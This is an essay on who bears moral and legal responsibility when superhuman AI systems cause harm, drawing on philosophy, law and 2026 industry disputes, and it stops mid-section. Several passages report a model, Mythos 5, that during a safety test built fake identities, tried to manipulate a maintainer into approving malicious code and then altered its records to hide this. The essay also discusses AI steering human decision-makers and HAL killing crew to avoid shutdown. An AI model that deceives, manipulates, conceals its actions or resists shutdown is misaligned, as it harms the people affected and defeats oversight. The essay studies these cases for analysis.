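# Who acts and who is responsible when artificial minds far exceed human abilities

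## What it means to act, to cause and to be responsible

Responsibility for the actions of artificial intelligence (AI) is a problem in moral philosophy and law. When a person does harm with an ordinary tool, they answer for it because they decided how to use the tool and had a fair idea of what would follow. That reasoning is harder to apply to a superhuman system, an AI far more capable than any person at a given task. It is harder still to apply to a superintelligence, which would be that much more capable at nearly every task. Such a system might produce a plan that no person could devise or fully check. If people adopt the plan and it does harm, it is unclear who did the harm and who should answer for it.

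Many philosophers hold that responsibility stays with the people who build and use the machine. Some assign part of it to the machine. Others divide it among a group, or conclude that there is a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it. Another view is that people's decisions remain their own even when a superior mind advises them. The disagreement rests on a few older concepts that philosophers and lawyers developed with human beings in mind.

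### Agents and moral agents

In a loose sense, anything that brings about a change acts, as acid acts on metal, but philosophers usually mean something narrower. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* associates with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. An agent who acts intentionally may also do something unintended. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar they didn't know was there, and alerting the burglar is still something that person did.

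A more functional definition is easier to apply to machines and organisations. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises one from the philosopher Christian List. On his account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, and that electronic systems could too.

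In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, including planning, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this without outside control. On their account, a sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room each have a little agency, while a grain of sand tossed about by a current has none. The enactivist school uses the word more narrowly, tying agency to the way living things maintain themselves. Two of its members concluded in 2025 that large language models, the text-trained systems behind current AI assistants, are not agents.

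Being an agent is not enough for blame. A cat that knocks a vase off a shelf is an agent by List's definition, but nobody accuses it of wrongdoing. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can do wrong. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses a less demanding notion that includes children and some animals, but holds that responsibility also requires awareness of what one is doing, some foresight of the consequences, and control that responds to reasons. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when they differ. A person under hypnosis lacks it because they would do the same thing whatever the reasons.

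Philosophers dispute whether a company is a moral agent, but it can legally own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name either way.

### Four senses of "responsible"

An everyday example can separate the main meanings of "responsible", and this one is slightly adapted from *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. John, who works at a gym, presses a button on the wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm.

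John is causally responsible for the broken arm, whatever he knew or intended, because his pressing the button was one of its causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, adds that a cause need not be the only or most important one. Storms and earthquakes can be causes in this sense too.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act or outcome. An honest mistake about the button may clear John of blame, but most philosophers think it does not fully clear him if his ignorance was his own doing, for example because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Blame also depends on what Hart calls role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a role. Knowing the equipment was part of John's job, so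 a visitor who pressed the same button would have a better excuse.

Whatever the verdict on blame, Mary can ask John what he thought he was doing, and he owes her a reply. This is answerability. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe it as an obligation to explain and justify, and argue that it can hold regardless of fault. John might reply with a justification, which shows that he did nothing wrong. He might instead offer an excuse, which admits the wrong and gives a reason why blaming him for it would be unfair. Only if he can do neither does the way to blame stay open. (Philosophers also use "answerability" in other ways, some of them closer to blame.)

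Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Under the rule of vicarious liability, if John was careless, common-law courts can make the gym pay, as his employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A negligence claim, the most common route to compensation in these systems, has four parts: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the duty covers that kind of harm. Under strict product liability, Mary could also recover from the maker of a defective treadmill without proving that the maker was careless.

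### The conditions for moral responsibility

Porter sets out four conditions that a person normally has to meet to be morally responsible for an outcome. The person must be the right kind of agent and must have contributed causally to the outcome. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over it, and the knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what might happen. An infant fails the agency condition, and nobody considers blaming one. An adult who fails the control or knowledge condition is still a responsible person in general but has an excuse in that case.

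It takes little to contribute causally to an outcome, and many people do so in accidents with complex technology. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of accident reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to place the blame on any single person.

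Control is never complete, because every action depends on things outside the agent's power. It also need not be direct: someone who raises a paralysed arm with a lifting device still controls the arm. A person can therefore act through a machine and still be in control, but this becomes doubtful when their control over the machine is weak.

Philosophers disagree about how much the knowledge condition requires. Some say John must have believed that pressing the button could cause exactly this kind of harm, a broken arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. They also disagree about whether he must have had the danger in mind when he pressed the button or only been able to realise it. Many writers accept that it is enough for the harm to be reasonably foreseeable, meaning that a person in his place should have foreseen it.

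### What a large gap in ability does to these conditions

When a system far exceeds human abilities, people first lose some of their ability to foresee what it will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player could play as well as that player, so the weaker player can expect to lose without knowing how. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made entirely new moves. As Chai and Railton recount, its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. People who use such a system for practical work may know that it usually reaches its goal and that something could go wrong along the way, but not what. Whether such a general warning satisfies the knowledge condition is the same question as in the case of John's broken arm.

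People already base decisions on the output of much weaker systems without being able to follow how it was produced. Judges in several US states have used computer-generated risk scores in sentencing and parole, and a 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the program arrived at the scores, partly because the method was proprietary. Disclosing the method could have helped them understand the scores better, but disclosure would help less with reasoning too difficult for any human to follow.

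People may also be unable to check the system, or stop it, in time. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She loses the time she hoped to save if she approves each action, but if she looks only at the overall pattern, she may discover too late that the agent has cut a student off from supervision by declining a run of meetings. People might be unable to contain a superintelligence or switch it off at all, which *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls the control problem.

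Even with enough time to intervene, a person who doubts a system that is usually right has to decide whose judgement to trust. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook it for an attacking military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they thought the cruiser's advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. Deferring was a mistake in that case. If a system really did have more information, deferring would usually be right, and it would be hard to recognise when to refuse.

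A formal power to intervene may therefore matter little. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did a task that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how responsibility feels and leaves open whether the people without a choice were in fact less responsible.

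The remaining difficulty is that a far more capable system might predict what a person will decide and use the prediction to steer them. Steering means bringing about another agent's choice by selecting what that agent sees, hears or is offered. Search engines do a mild form of this when they rank results. A system that could predict an official's decisions well could choose, from many accurate descriptions of a plan, the one that would lead the official to approve the plan.

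Prediction and steering challenge the control condition in different ways. In a 1969 thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Jones who is considering an action. Another man, Black, wants him to perform it and will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Black sees that Jones will go ahead anyway and does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, since he acted for his own reasons. Critics doubt that Black could be certain of the choice unless something had already determined it, in which case they would question whether Jones was responsible. The case of a steered person is less clear, because they also act on reasons, but another agent has arranged which reasons they notice.

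There is some evidence that present systems attempt this. Fourie recounts a case disclosed by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released, researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

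The systems of late 2026 only partly fit this description. They outperform people at some tasks and do long pieces of work with little supervision, so people already have trouble predicting what they will do and checking their work in ordinary use. None is a superintelligence, people still set most of their goals, and a system that could steer any chosen official remains hypothetical.

### An invented case: the power authority

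In a hypothetical case, a regional power authority asks a superhuman system to cut costs and outages. The system proposes a plan for running the grid that none of the authority's engineers can understand. Any one of three officials can approve the plan, but all three sign it, and the authority puts it into effect. A year later a hospital loses power because of the plan, and patients die.

Each official can truthfully say that the plan would have gone ahead without their signature. Nobody at the authority could have predicted this particular outage, although everyone there knew that they could not understand the plan and that hospitals depend on electricity. The case leaves open whether the system predicted the outage and whether it worded its proposal to get the signatures. The answer to either question might change the verdict.

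Several parties could be responsible. The developer, the company that built the system, contributed to the deaths and knew in general what the system could do, but never saw the plan. The authority is both the deployer, which put the system to work, and, through its staff, the user, which gave the instructions. It chose the goal, and the patients' families would probably sue it first. The officials were free to refuse, but did not understand what they were approving. The system devised the plan and may have been the only party able to foresee the outage, but it may not be a moral agent. Perhaps they are all responsible as a group, in a way that none of them is individually. Or perhaps no one is to blame for the deaths, even if the authority still owes the families an explanation and a court orders someone to pay.

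## The view that the people who build and use the system are responsible

After the hospital deaths in the power authority case, most people would look for someone to blame at the authority or at the company that built the system. Some philosophers think people would be right to do so, even if the system were far more capable. Some of their reasons hold up better than others as machines improve.

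### Machines as instruments

A driver who runs someone over cannot pass the blame to the car. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, reason in much the same way about machines that make decisions:

1. People are responsible for what they do by means of an instrument.
2. A machine is an instrument, however able it is, because people make it, put it to work and choose what it is for.
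3. People are therefore responsible for what they do by means of a machine.

Johnson and Keith Miller call artificial agents "tethered to humans". In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) borrows the phrase and describes such machines as moral proxies, which extend the agency of the people they act for. Bryson also has the practical worry that a company could easily escape blame if it could treat its robot as the guilty party.

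One can accept this argument and still believe that machines are agents. Sebastian Köhler grants in "Instrumental Robots" (2020) that some machines act and decide for themselves in a limited sense, but he holds that people can use an agent as an instrument. For example, someone who sets a trained dog on a neighbour is using the dog as an instrument.

It may still be unclear which people a machine acts for. Thoma shows that a machine's user and the designers and regulators who control many machines have reason to want different attitudes to risk. A user who faces a decision once may sensibly prefer a safe option to a gamble with a slightly better average result, but a designer whose machines make thousands of such decisions will almost certainly do better overall if they all take the gamble. If the developer built that willingness to gamble into the power authority's system, the system may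 have accepted a small chance of disaster that the authority's own staff would have refused. Some of the responsibility would then move from the authority to the developer.

The argument is hardest to apply to a tool that chooses its own means. Unlike someone using a hammer, a person who asks a superhuman system to reduce outages chooses only the goal, and may be unable to understand the method even afterwards. They certainly let the system choose the method, but if that method cuts off a hospital's power, it is less clear that they cut it off. Similarly, a client who tells a builder to finish by Friday has not chosen to leave a gas pipe loose. The builder can be blamed for the pipe, but a machine that is not a moral agent cannot be blamed for the power cut. That is a reason to keep looking for a responsible person, though there may not be one. People must still meet the control and knowledge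 conditions to be responsible, and calling the machine a tool does not show that they do. If the system steered the officials into signing, it seems more accurate to call them its instruments.

### Knowingly creating a risk

A drunk driver may have lost control of the car well before it hits someone. People blame the driver anyway, for the earlier decision to drive. The same reasoning can apply to AI:

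1. Anyone who knowingly exposes others to a serious risk must answer for the harm that results, even if they could not have foreseen that particular harm.
2. People who build or use a powerful system that they cannot understand or reliably control knowingly expose others to a serious risk.
3. They must therefore answer for the harm that results.

As systems become more capable, the particular harm one might cause becomes harder to foresee, even though the general danger is more obvious. People who had no reason to expect trouble have a good excuse if they didn't know what a system would do. But if they knew in advance that they couldn't predict its behavior, offering that excuse is closer to admitting fault. Some philosophers therefore argue that the fault occurs when people put a machine to work with less control over it than the task requires, and that they have a duty to close that gap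 beforehand.

Taking a risk is often right, however. A surgeon who performs a necessary operation with the patient's consent knows that a few patients die of it. If one dies even though the surgeon did everything properly, the family can ask for an explanation but should not blame the surgeon. So the argument supports holding people answerable whenever they knowingly risk other people's safety, but blaming them only when the risk was unjustified. Whether it was justified depends on what people could have known at the time about the benefits, alternatives and possible precautions, and on whether those in danger had agreed, not on how the decision turned out.

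With a superhuman system, people may struggle to tell whether a risk is justified, because the best available estimate may be the system's own. A long record of success gives them some reason to trust the system, but less reason to trust it about rare disasters. If each of its plans had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the system would still have a better than one-in-three chance of producing a thousand plans without causing any.

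### Taking responsibility without fault

When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, a good parent apologises and pays for the glass, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented it. A passer-by who did the same would be generous. A parent who refused, on the grounds that it was not their fault, would have misunderstood something about being a parent. The philosopher Trystan Goetze calls this kind of tie moral entanglement, and argues that computing professionals have it with the systems they design:

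1. People who are closely enough tied to the source of a harm ought to take responsibility for it, even if they are not at fault.
2. The makers of an AI system are closely enough tied to it.
3. They ought therefore to take responsibility for the harm it does, even if they are not at fault.

In practice this would mean apologising, explaining what happened, repairing the damage and trying to prevent a repeat.

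*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) discusses a more limited view, held by the philosopher Elinor Mason. She thinks people can take responsibility for things they did without full control, such as acting on a bias, but she does not consider this a duty. She also limits it to a person's own actions and finds its value in personal relationships. A developer has no such relationship with the patients in a hospital, and it did not cut off their power itself. Goetze's argument therefore works only if the tie between maker and product is strong enough to create a duty by itself.

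A stronger proposal is that a military commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Such a promise could create a duty to resign or to pay, but it probably could not make the commander guilty, since an innocent person does not become guilty by volunteering to take the blame.

Goetze's argument does not rely on foresight or control, so it loses the least force as systems become more capable. A parent's duty fades as the child becomes able to recognise a wrong and make amends for it. A system might overtake its makers in ability within months, but until it can also do these things, its makers have no one to pass their duty to. However, the argument never justifies blaming the makers. Gogoshin, who doubts that blame does much good in general, would consider this a small loss, and thinks that the people and agendas behind AI matter more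 than how hard it is to understand or control.

### Prior control and expected benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible. The idea is to find the people who once had control and used it, for their own gain, in a way that led to its loss:

1. In such cases, responsibility should fall mainly on people who intentionally and voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that caused the later lack of control, and who expected to benefit personally.
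2. Every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person.
3. There is therefore always someone to hold responsible.

A commuter who switches on a car's self-driving mode in order to sleep would meet both conditions if the car then hit someone.

The second premise is doubtful. A volunteer might release a powerful system free of charge, or a civil servant might adopt one on orders and gain nothing by it. Counting satisfaction or job security as a benefit would include these people, but almost everyone expects to benefit in some such way from almost everything they do, so the condition would exclude almost no one. It is also unclear why benefit should affect blame, because a reckless act is just as reckless when the person expects to gain nothing from it. Benefit is a better reason for making someone pay compensation, since people who gain from a risk should not leave strangers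 with the losses.

With more capable systems, people could also lose control long before any harm occurs. If a company's system designs its successor, and the successor designs the next one, the last free decision by a person may come years earlier. Under Gong's rule, whoever made that decision would still be responsible, even if they knew almost nothing about the system that caused the harm.

### "If we had not built it, others would have"

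Developers can reply to all of these arguments that refusing to build would have changed nothing. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends the factual claim behind this reply. It was written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The essay points out that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay adds that attempts to hold back useful technologies tend to fail, as when the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. It argues that nuclear power was easier to limit because coal and gas could replace it, but that nothing can replace full automation,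 so people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

A builder could use this reasoning as a moral defence, arguing that people are to blame for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and that someone else would have built the same system. Barnett and colleagues do not use it as an excuse, because they think full automation would be good. *Water Above the Ocean* largely shares their determinism but objects that they spend only a paragraph and a half on that claim and offer no evidence for it.

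Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied that the essay leaves out the possibility of people acting together. Humanity is not very coordinated, but it could become more so and then choose which technologies to develop. Kulveit also suspected that people who have staked their careers and fortunes on automation will work hard not to see that they have a choice. They may still be right, whatever their motives, but history gives a better reason to doubt them. China kept silk-making from spreading west for several centuries, although foreigners had much to gain from it, and the number of nuclear weapons has fallen since the Cold War. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can also influence which technologies come first. Even Barnett and colleagues allow that delay may be possible. If a few years' delay would give people time to make a dangerous system safer, whoever builds it early has made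 a difference.

The moral premise is weaker still. A hired killer who says that the client would have found someone else is still a murderer. The defence is more persuasive when the builder claims to do the job better than the alternative. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who cares only about results will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignores what it would mean for George to spend his life on work he considers wrong. On either view, George would no longer be claiming that his choice makes no difference. He would be claiming that it makes things less bad, and he would need evidence for that.

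### The dispute of November 2026

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is in something like George's position. In June 2026 it warned that AI might soon be able to develop itself without human involvement. *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) reported its call for the industry to build a "brake pedal". In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly supported what Coxon had said. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, although he considered the risk from current models low.

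On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the Center also charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the listing raised more than $81 billion, so Anthropic would easily meet Gong's benefit condition. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including the philosophers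 R. Jay Wallace and Christopher Kutz, who have written books on moral responsibility and on complicity.

Another signer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is unsure whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because one can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

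Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it. He thinks a careful company can improve the whole industry. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

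In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down, admit outside evaluators and accept legal limits on self-improvement. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in the company's training. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safer.

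Anthropic knows of the danger, so the dispute is about whether the risk is justified. Amodei's defence depends on the world being safer with the company than without it, and the evidence for that is mixed. The critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety research when that matters most. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic may not be safe enough even if it is safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

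Blaming Anthropic more because it gave warnings would be odd, since a rival could then avoid that blame by keeping quiet. The knowledge condition prevents this because it also covers what people should have known. But the people in danger have not agreed to the risk, and warning them is not the same as getting their permission.

Both sides favour some form of binding coordination. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* notes that Anthropic's support for legally enforceable limits broadly overlaps with what Coxon proposed. A company that says it cannot safely stop alone has a particular duty to help make it possible for everyone to stop together. Amodei's proposals for legislation count in Anthropic's favour, but if the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, as alleged, that counts heavily against it.

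### Who answers for the hospital deaths

On this view, the power authority is the first to be held responsible. Its staff knew they could not understand the plan and that hospitals depend on electricity, so they knowingly risked patients' lives. Suppose outages on the old grid killed about ten people a year, and the system's record gave good reason to expect two under the new plan. Adopting the plan could then be justified, and the deaths would not prove otherwise. But even without understanding the plan, the authority could have checked that every hospital had working backup power, or tried the plan in one district first. If it skipped such precautions without good reason, the people who made that decision are to blame.

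The officials cannot excuse themselves by saying the plan would have gone ahead without any one of their signatures. Each could have asked about hospitals before signing, whatever the other two did. They have a better excuse if the system worded its proposal so that they would not think to ask.

In that case the developer bears more responsibility. It never saw the plan, but if it knew that its systems sometimes manipulate people, as Mythos 5 tried to do during a test, it should have warned the authority or refused to supply the system for such work. If it tested the system carefully and passed on what it found, it may not be to blame, though it still ought to help explain the failure and repair the harm. The plan may also have failed in a way that no person could have guarded against, even though everyone took reasonable care. No person would then be to blame, but the authority and the developer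 would still owe the families an explanation and help.

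## The view that the machine itself is responsible

If no person is to blame for the hospital deaths, perhaps the system that devised the plan is. The argument for blaming a machine has three steps:

1. Anything that acts on goals and beliefs, has more than one option and controls which one it takes can make choices.
2. Anything that makes choices, and can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, can be to blame for what it chooses.
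3. A machine could do all of these things, so a machine could be to blame.

Few machines come close to being morally responsible for what they do. In 1981 a malfunctioning robot arm at a factory in Japan pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him to death. A Philadelphia newspaper reported that a robot had killed a man. The arm was causally responsible for his death, as a falling tree can be, but it did not understand what it was doing.

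### HAL and its excuses

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares that accident with the killings in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, makes a mistake and discovers that two astronauts are thinking of disconnecting it. It kills one of them and three hibernating crew members before the other astronaut, Dave, shuts it down.

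Murder requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea* in English and American law. Dennett points out that this means having certain purposes and beliefs, with or without feelings, so a cold-blooded killer is just as guilty as any other. Even a chess computer meets part of this standard. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, people could best explain its moves by attributing to it goals and beliefs about the position. But it could not consider cheating, and nothing else it could do on a chessboard would have been morally wrong.

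Deep Blue also lacked what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. For example, a smoker who wishes she didn't want a cigarette has a desire about a desire. Dennett thinks nothing can be morally responsible without this capacity. A machine that lacks it can pursue a goal but cannot ask whether the goal is worth pursuing, notice that its thinking is stuck, or learn from criticism. It also cannot be sincere or insincere. HAL seems to have the capacity. It complains that it can't shake off a suspicion about the mission, and it assures Dave of its enthusiasm when it has good reason to lie.

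Dennett then considers the excuses that a lawyer might offer for HAL, including insanity. HAL may have states that work much as emotions do, and the strain of concealing the truth about its mission may have caused something like a breakdown. If so, HAL would be less responsible, as a person would be.

Another excuse is brainwashing, since other people trained HAL for the mission. Teachers also shape minds, so Dennett asks whether the agent can still think for itself by changing its mind in response to evidence and argument. The only sign that HAL could not is that it made a mistake, although its makers considered it incapable of error. Dennett finds this weak evidence, because a machine that takes the shortcuts intelligence requires will sometimes be wrong.

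Duress, by contrast, excuses people who are thinking clearly but have an overwhelming reason to do harm, such as saving their own lives. Dennett would tell the jury that disconnecting HAL was more like assault than murder, because Dave could have reversed it, but that HAL may not have known this. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail if it were disconnected.

This might excuse an attack on Dave. It is a poor excuse for killing three people who were asleep and threatening nobody, and English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder. Dennett leaves the verdict open. Nobody would ask whether the robot arm in Japan was insane or acting under duress, because excuses matter only for something that could be guilty without them. HAL is therefore a murderer if all its excuses fail.

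### Whether a real machine can choose

HAL's creators could decide what it wanted and believed, but with a real machine, people have to work this out from what it does. According to List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, something has free will if it acts towards goals because of states such as beliefs and desires, if it sometimes has more than one action open to it, and if those states make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to whether her arm goes up.

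For each condition, List tests whether it belongs in the best explanation of how the thing behaves. Physicists believe in gravity for the same sort of reason. A thermostat fails the test because a mechanical explanation leaves nothing out and is simpler than saying that the thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. List thinks a simple chess computer fails too.

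Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that tried to trick a software maintainer during a safety test, does much better on the first condition. Its fake identities can be explained as a way to get its code approved, while listing the billions of multiplications behind them would explain very little. Sceptics reply that language models merely produce likely-sounding text, and that their answers change too easily with the wording of a question to express real beliefs. List answers that an accurate picture of the world would help a system predict text, so training might produce one as a by-product. He cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode places and times. A model that pursues one goal through a long series of steps is even stronger evidence.

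On the second condition, Mythos 5 could apparently have submitted its code openly or given up. One objection is that a computer's complete state, down to every circuit, may allow only one next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The same goals and beliefs could go with many different states of the circuits, which could lead to different actions, so several actions remain possible at the level of goals and beliefs. Critics may object that leaving out detail is not the same as having options. But this objection would also apply to people if physics fixed the movements of every neuron, so it gives no reason to think that only people can choose. Choices can also be predictable, as when List's friends know that he will order a drink without alcohol.

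The third condition requires that the model would not have invented the identities without the goal of getting its code approved, and that with this goal it would also have invented them in similar circumstances. One episode cannot establish this, but testers can run a model many times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. If the deception disappears when they reword an irrelevant sentence, the goal did not really control the model's behavior. If it disappears only when they change the goal, the model meets the condition.

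A current system can therefore come close to having free will in List's modest sense. He says responsibility also requires moral cognition, which animals arguably lack. Mythos 5 covered its tracks when challenged, so it could apparently work out that people would object, but a dog that hides after stealing a sausage may have worked out the same thing. Current models can also explain why deceiving people is wrong, but this matters only if such reasons sometimes change what the models do. One lapse doesn't show that they never do, since people also lie while knowing they shouldn't.

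The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided the question of inner experience. As List recounts, they argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without free will or mental states, as long as it interacts with its surroundings, adapts, and could have acted differently had it chosen to. This use of "moral agent" is much broader than usual, and they did not think such agents need be responsible. On their account, one could say that a program that unfairly rejects loan applicants acts badly and that someone should correct it. Talking this way may be useful, but it does not make the program a fitting target of blame.

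### Life, consciousness and punishment

Enactivists would deny that such machines act at all, because the machines are not alive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has something at stake because it will die without food, whereas a language model loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. The researcher Keith Farnsworth makes a related point about free will. He thinks robots fall short mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", roughly things whose parts and whole exist by means of each other.

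Having something at stake may explain why organisms act, but it is unclear why an agent would need it to do wrong. Someone who no longer cares whether they live can still commit murder. Engineers might also build a machine that repairs and powers itself, and it would be strange if that ability made the machine guilty of a lie for which it would otherwise be innocent.

A more common requirement is that a guilty mind be conscious. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä describe a version from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who thinks that understanding what is wrong partly consists in having the right moral feelings. Dennett would reply that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder. But Spock presumably has experiences even if he has no emotions, so his example doesn't show that a machine that experiences nothing could be guilty.

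*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge whether non-human beings are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. But people could tell gold from brass long before they knew anything about atoms, and its atoms were still what made it gold. In the same way, consciousness could be necessary for moral agency even if people can recognise moral agents without checking for it. Perhaps a being that has never felt anything can know that pain is bad only in the way that a colour-blind person knows that ripe tomatoes are red. But a colour-blind driver who knows that the top light means stop is to blame for driving through it. A machine that reliably understood what hurts people, and why they object, might likewise know enough to do wrong. The driver can see other things, however, and it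 remains unclear whether such knowledge is enough for a being with no experiences at all.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that holding someone responsible makes sense only if punishment and reward are at least conceivable, and that nobody can punish robots because they cannot suffer. Retraining a model does seem more like repairing it than punishing it. But a murderer who dies before the trial is still responsible for the murder, even though nobody can punish him. Sparrow's point is a better reason to doubt that blaming machines would do much good than to deny that they can be responsible, and the law could refuse to treat them as persons for that reason. A machine's guilt also would not make its owner innocent, just as one burglar's guilt does not reduce his partner's.

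### The objection that machines are designed

Most arguments against blaming machines depend on machines lacking some ability, and engineers can always reply that a later model will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that a machine has every relevant ability, including consciousness, emotion and critical reflection on its own values. They argue that such a machine might still not be responsible because of how it came to have these abilities.

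Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has a fuller life and works less. After failing to persuade Beth to change, the dean has scientists secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is glad to, but her new devotion does not seem to be her own. If two people with the same values can differ in this way, responsibility depends partly on how they came to have those values. A machine gets its values from engineers, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it is in Beth's position.

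One reply is that genes and parents also give people values they did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä answer in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that a person can be responsible even if outside influence completely determines what they do, as long as their choices come from authentic goals and values. They then need to explain what makes values authentic. The scientists erased values Beth already had, but a new machine has no earlier values to erase. In their earlier paper, they imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows sick of killing and turns into a peace activist, and they ask whether a robot could change like that. A robot with the powers of reflection they grant it presumably could.

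Philosophers have used stories like Beth's mainly to ask whether people could be responsible if determinism were true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey the debate. Its best-known argument comes from Derk Pereboom, who describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a victim called White for selfish reasons:

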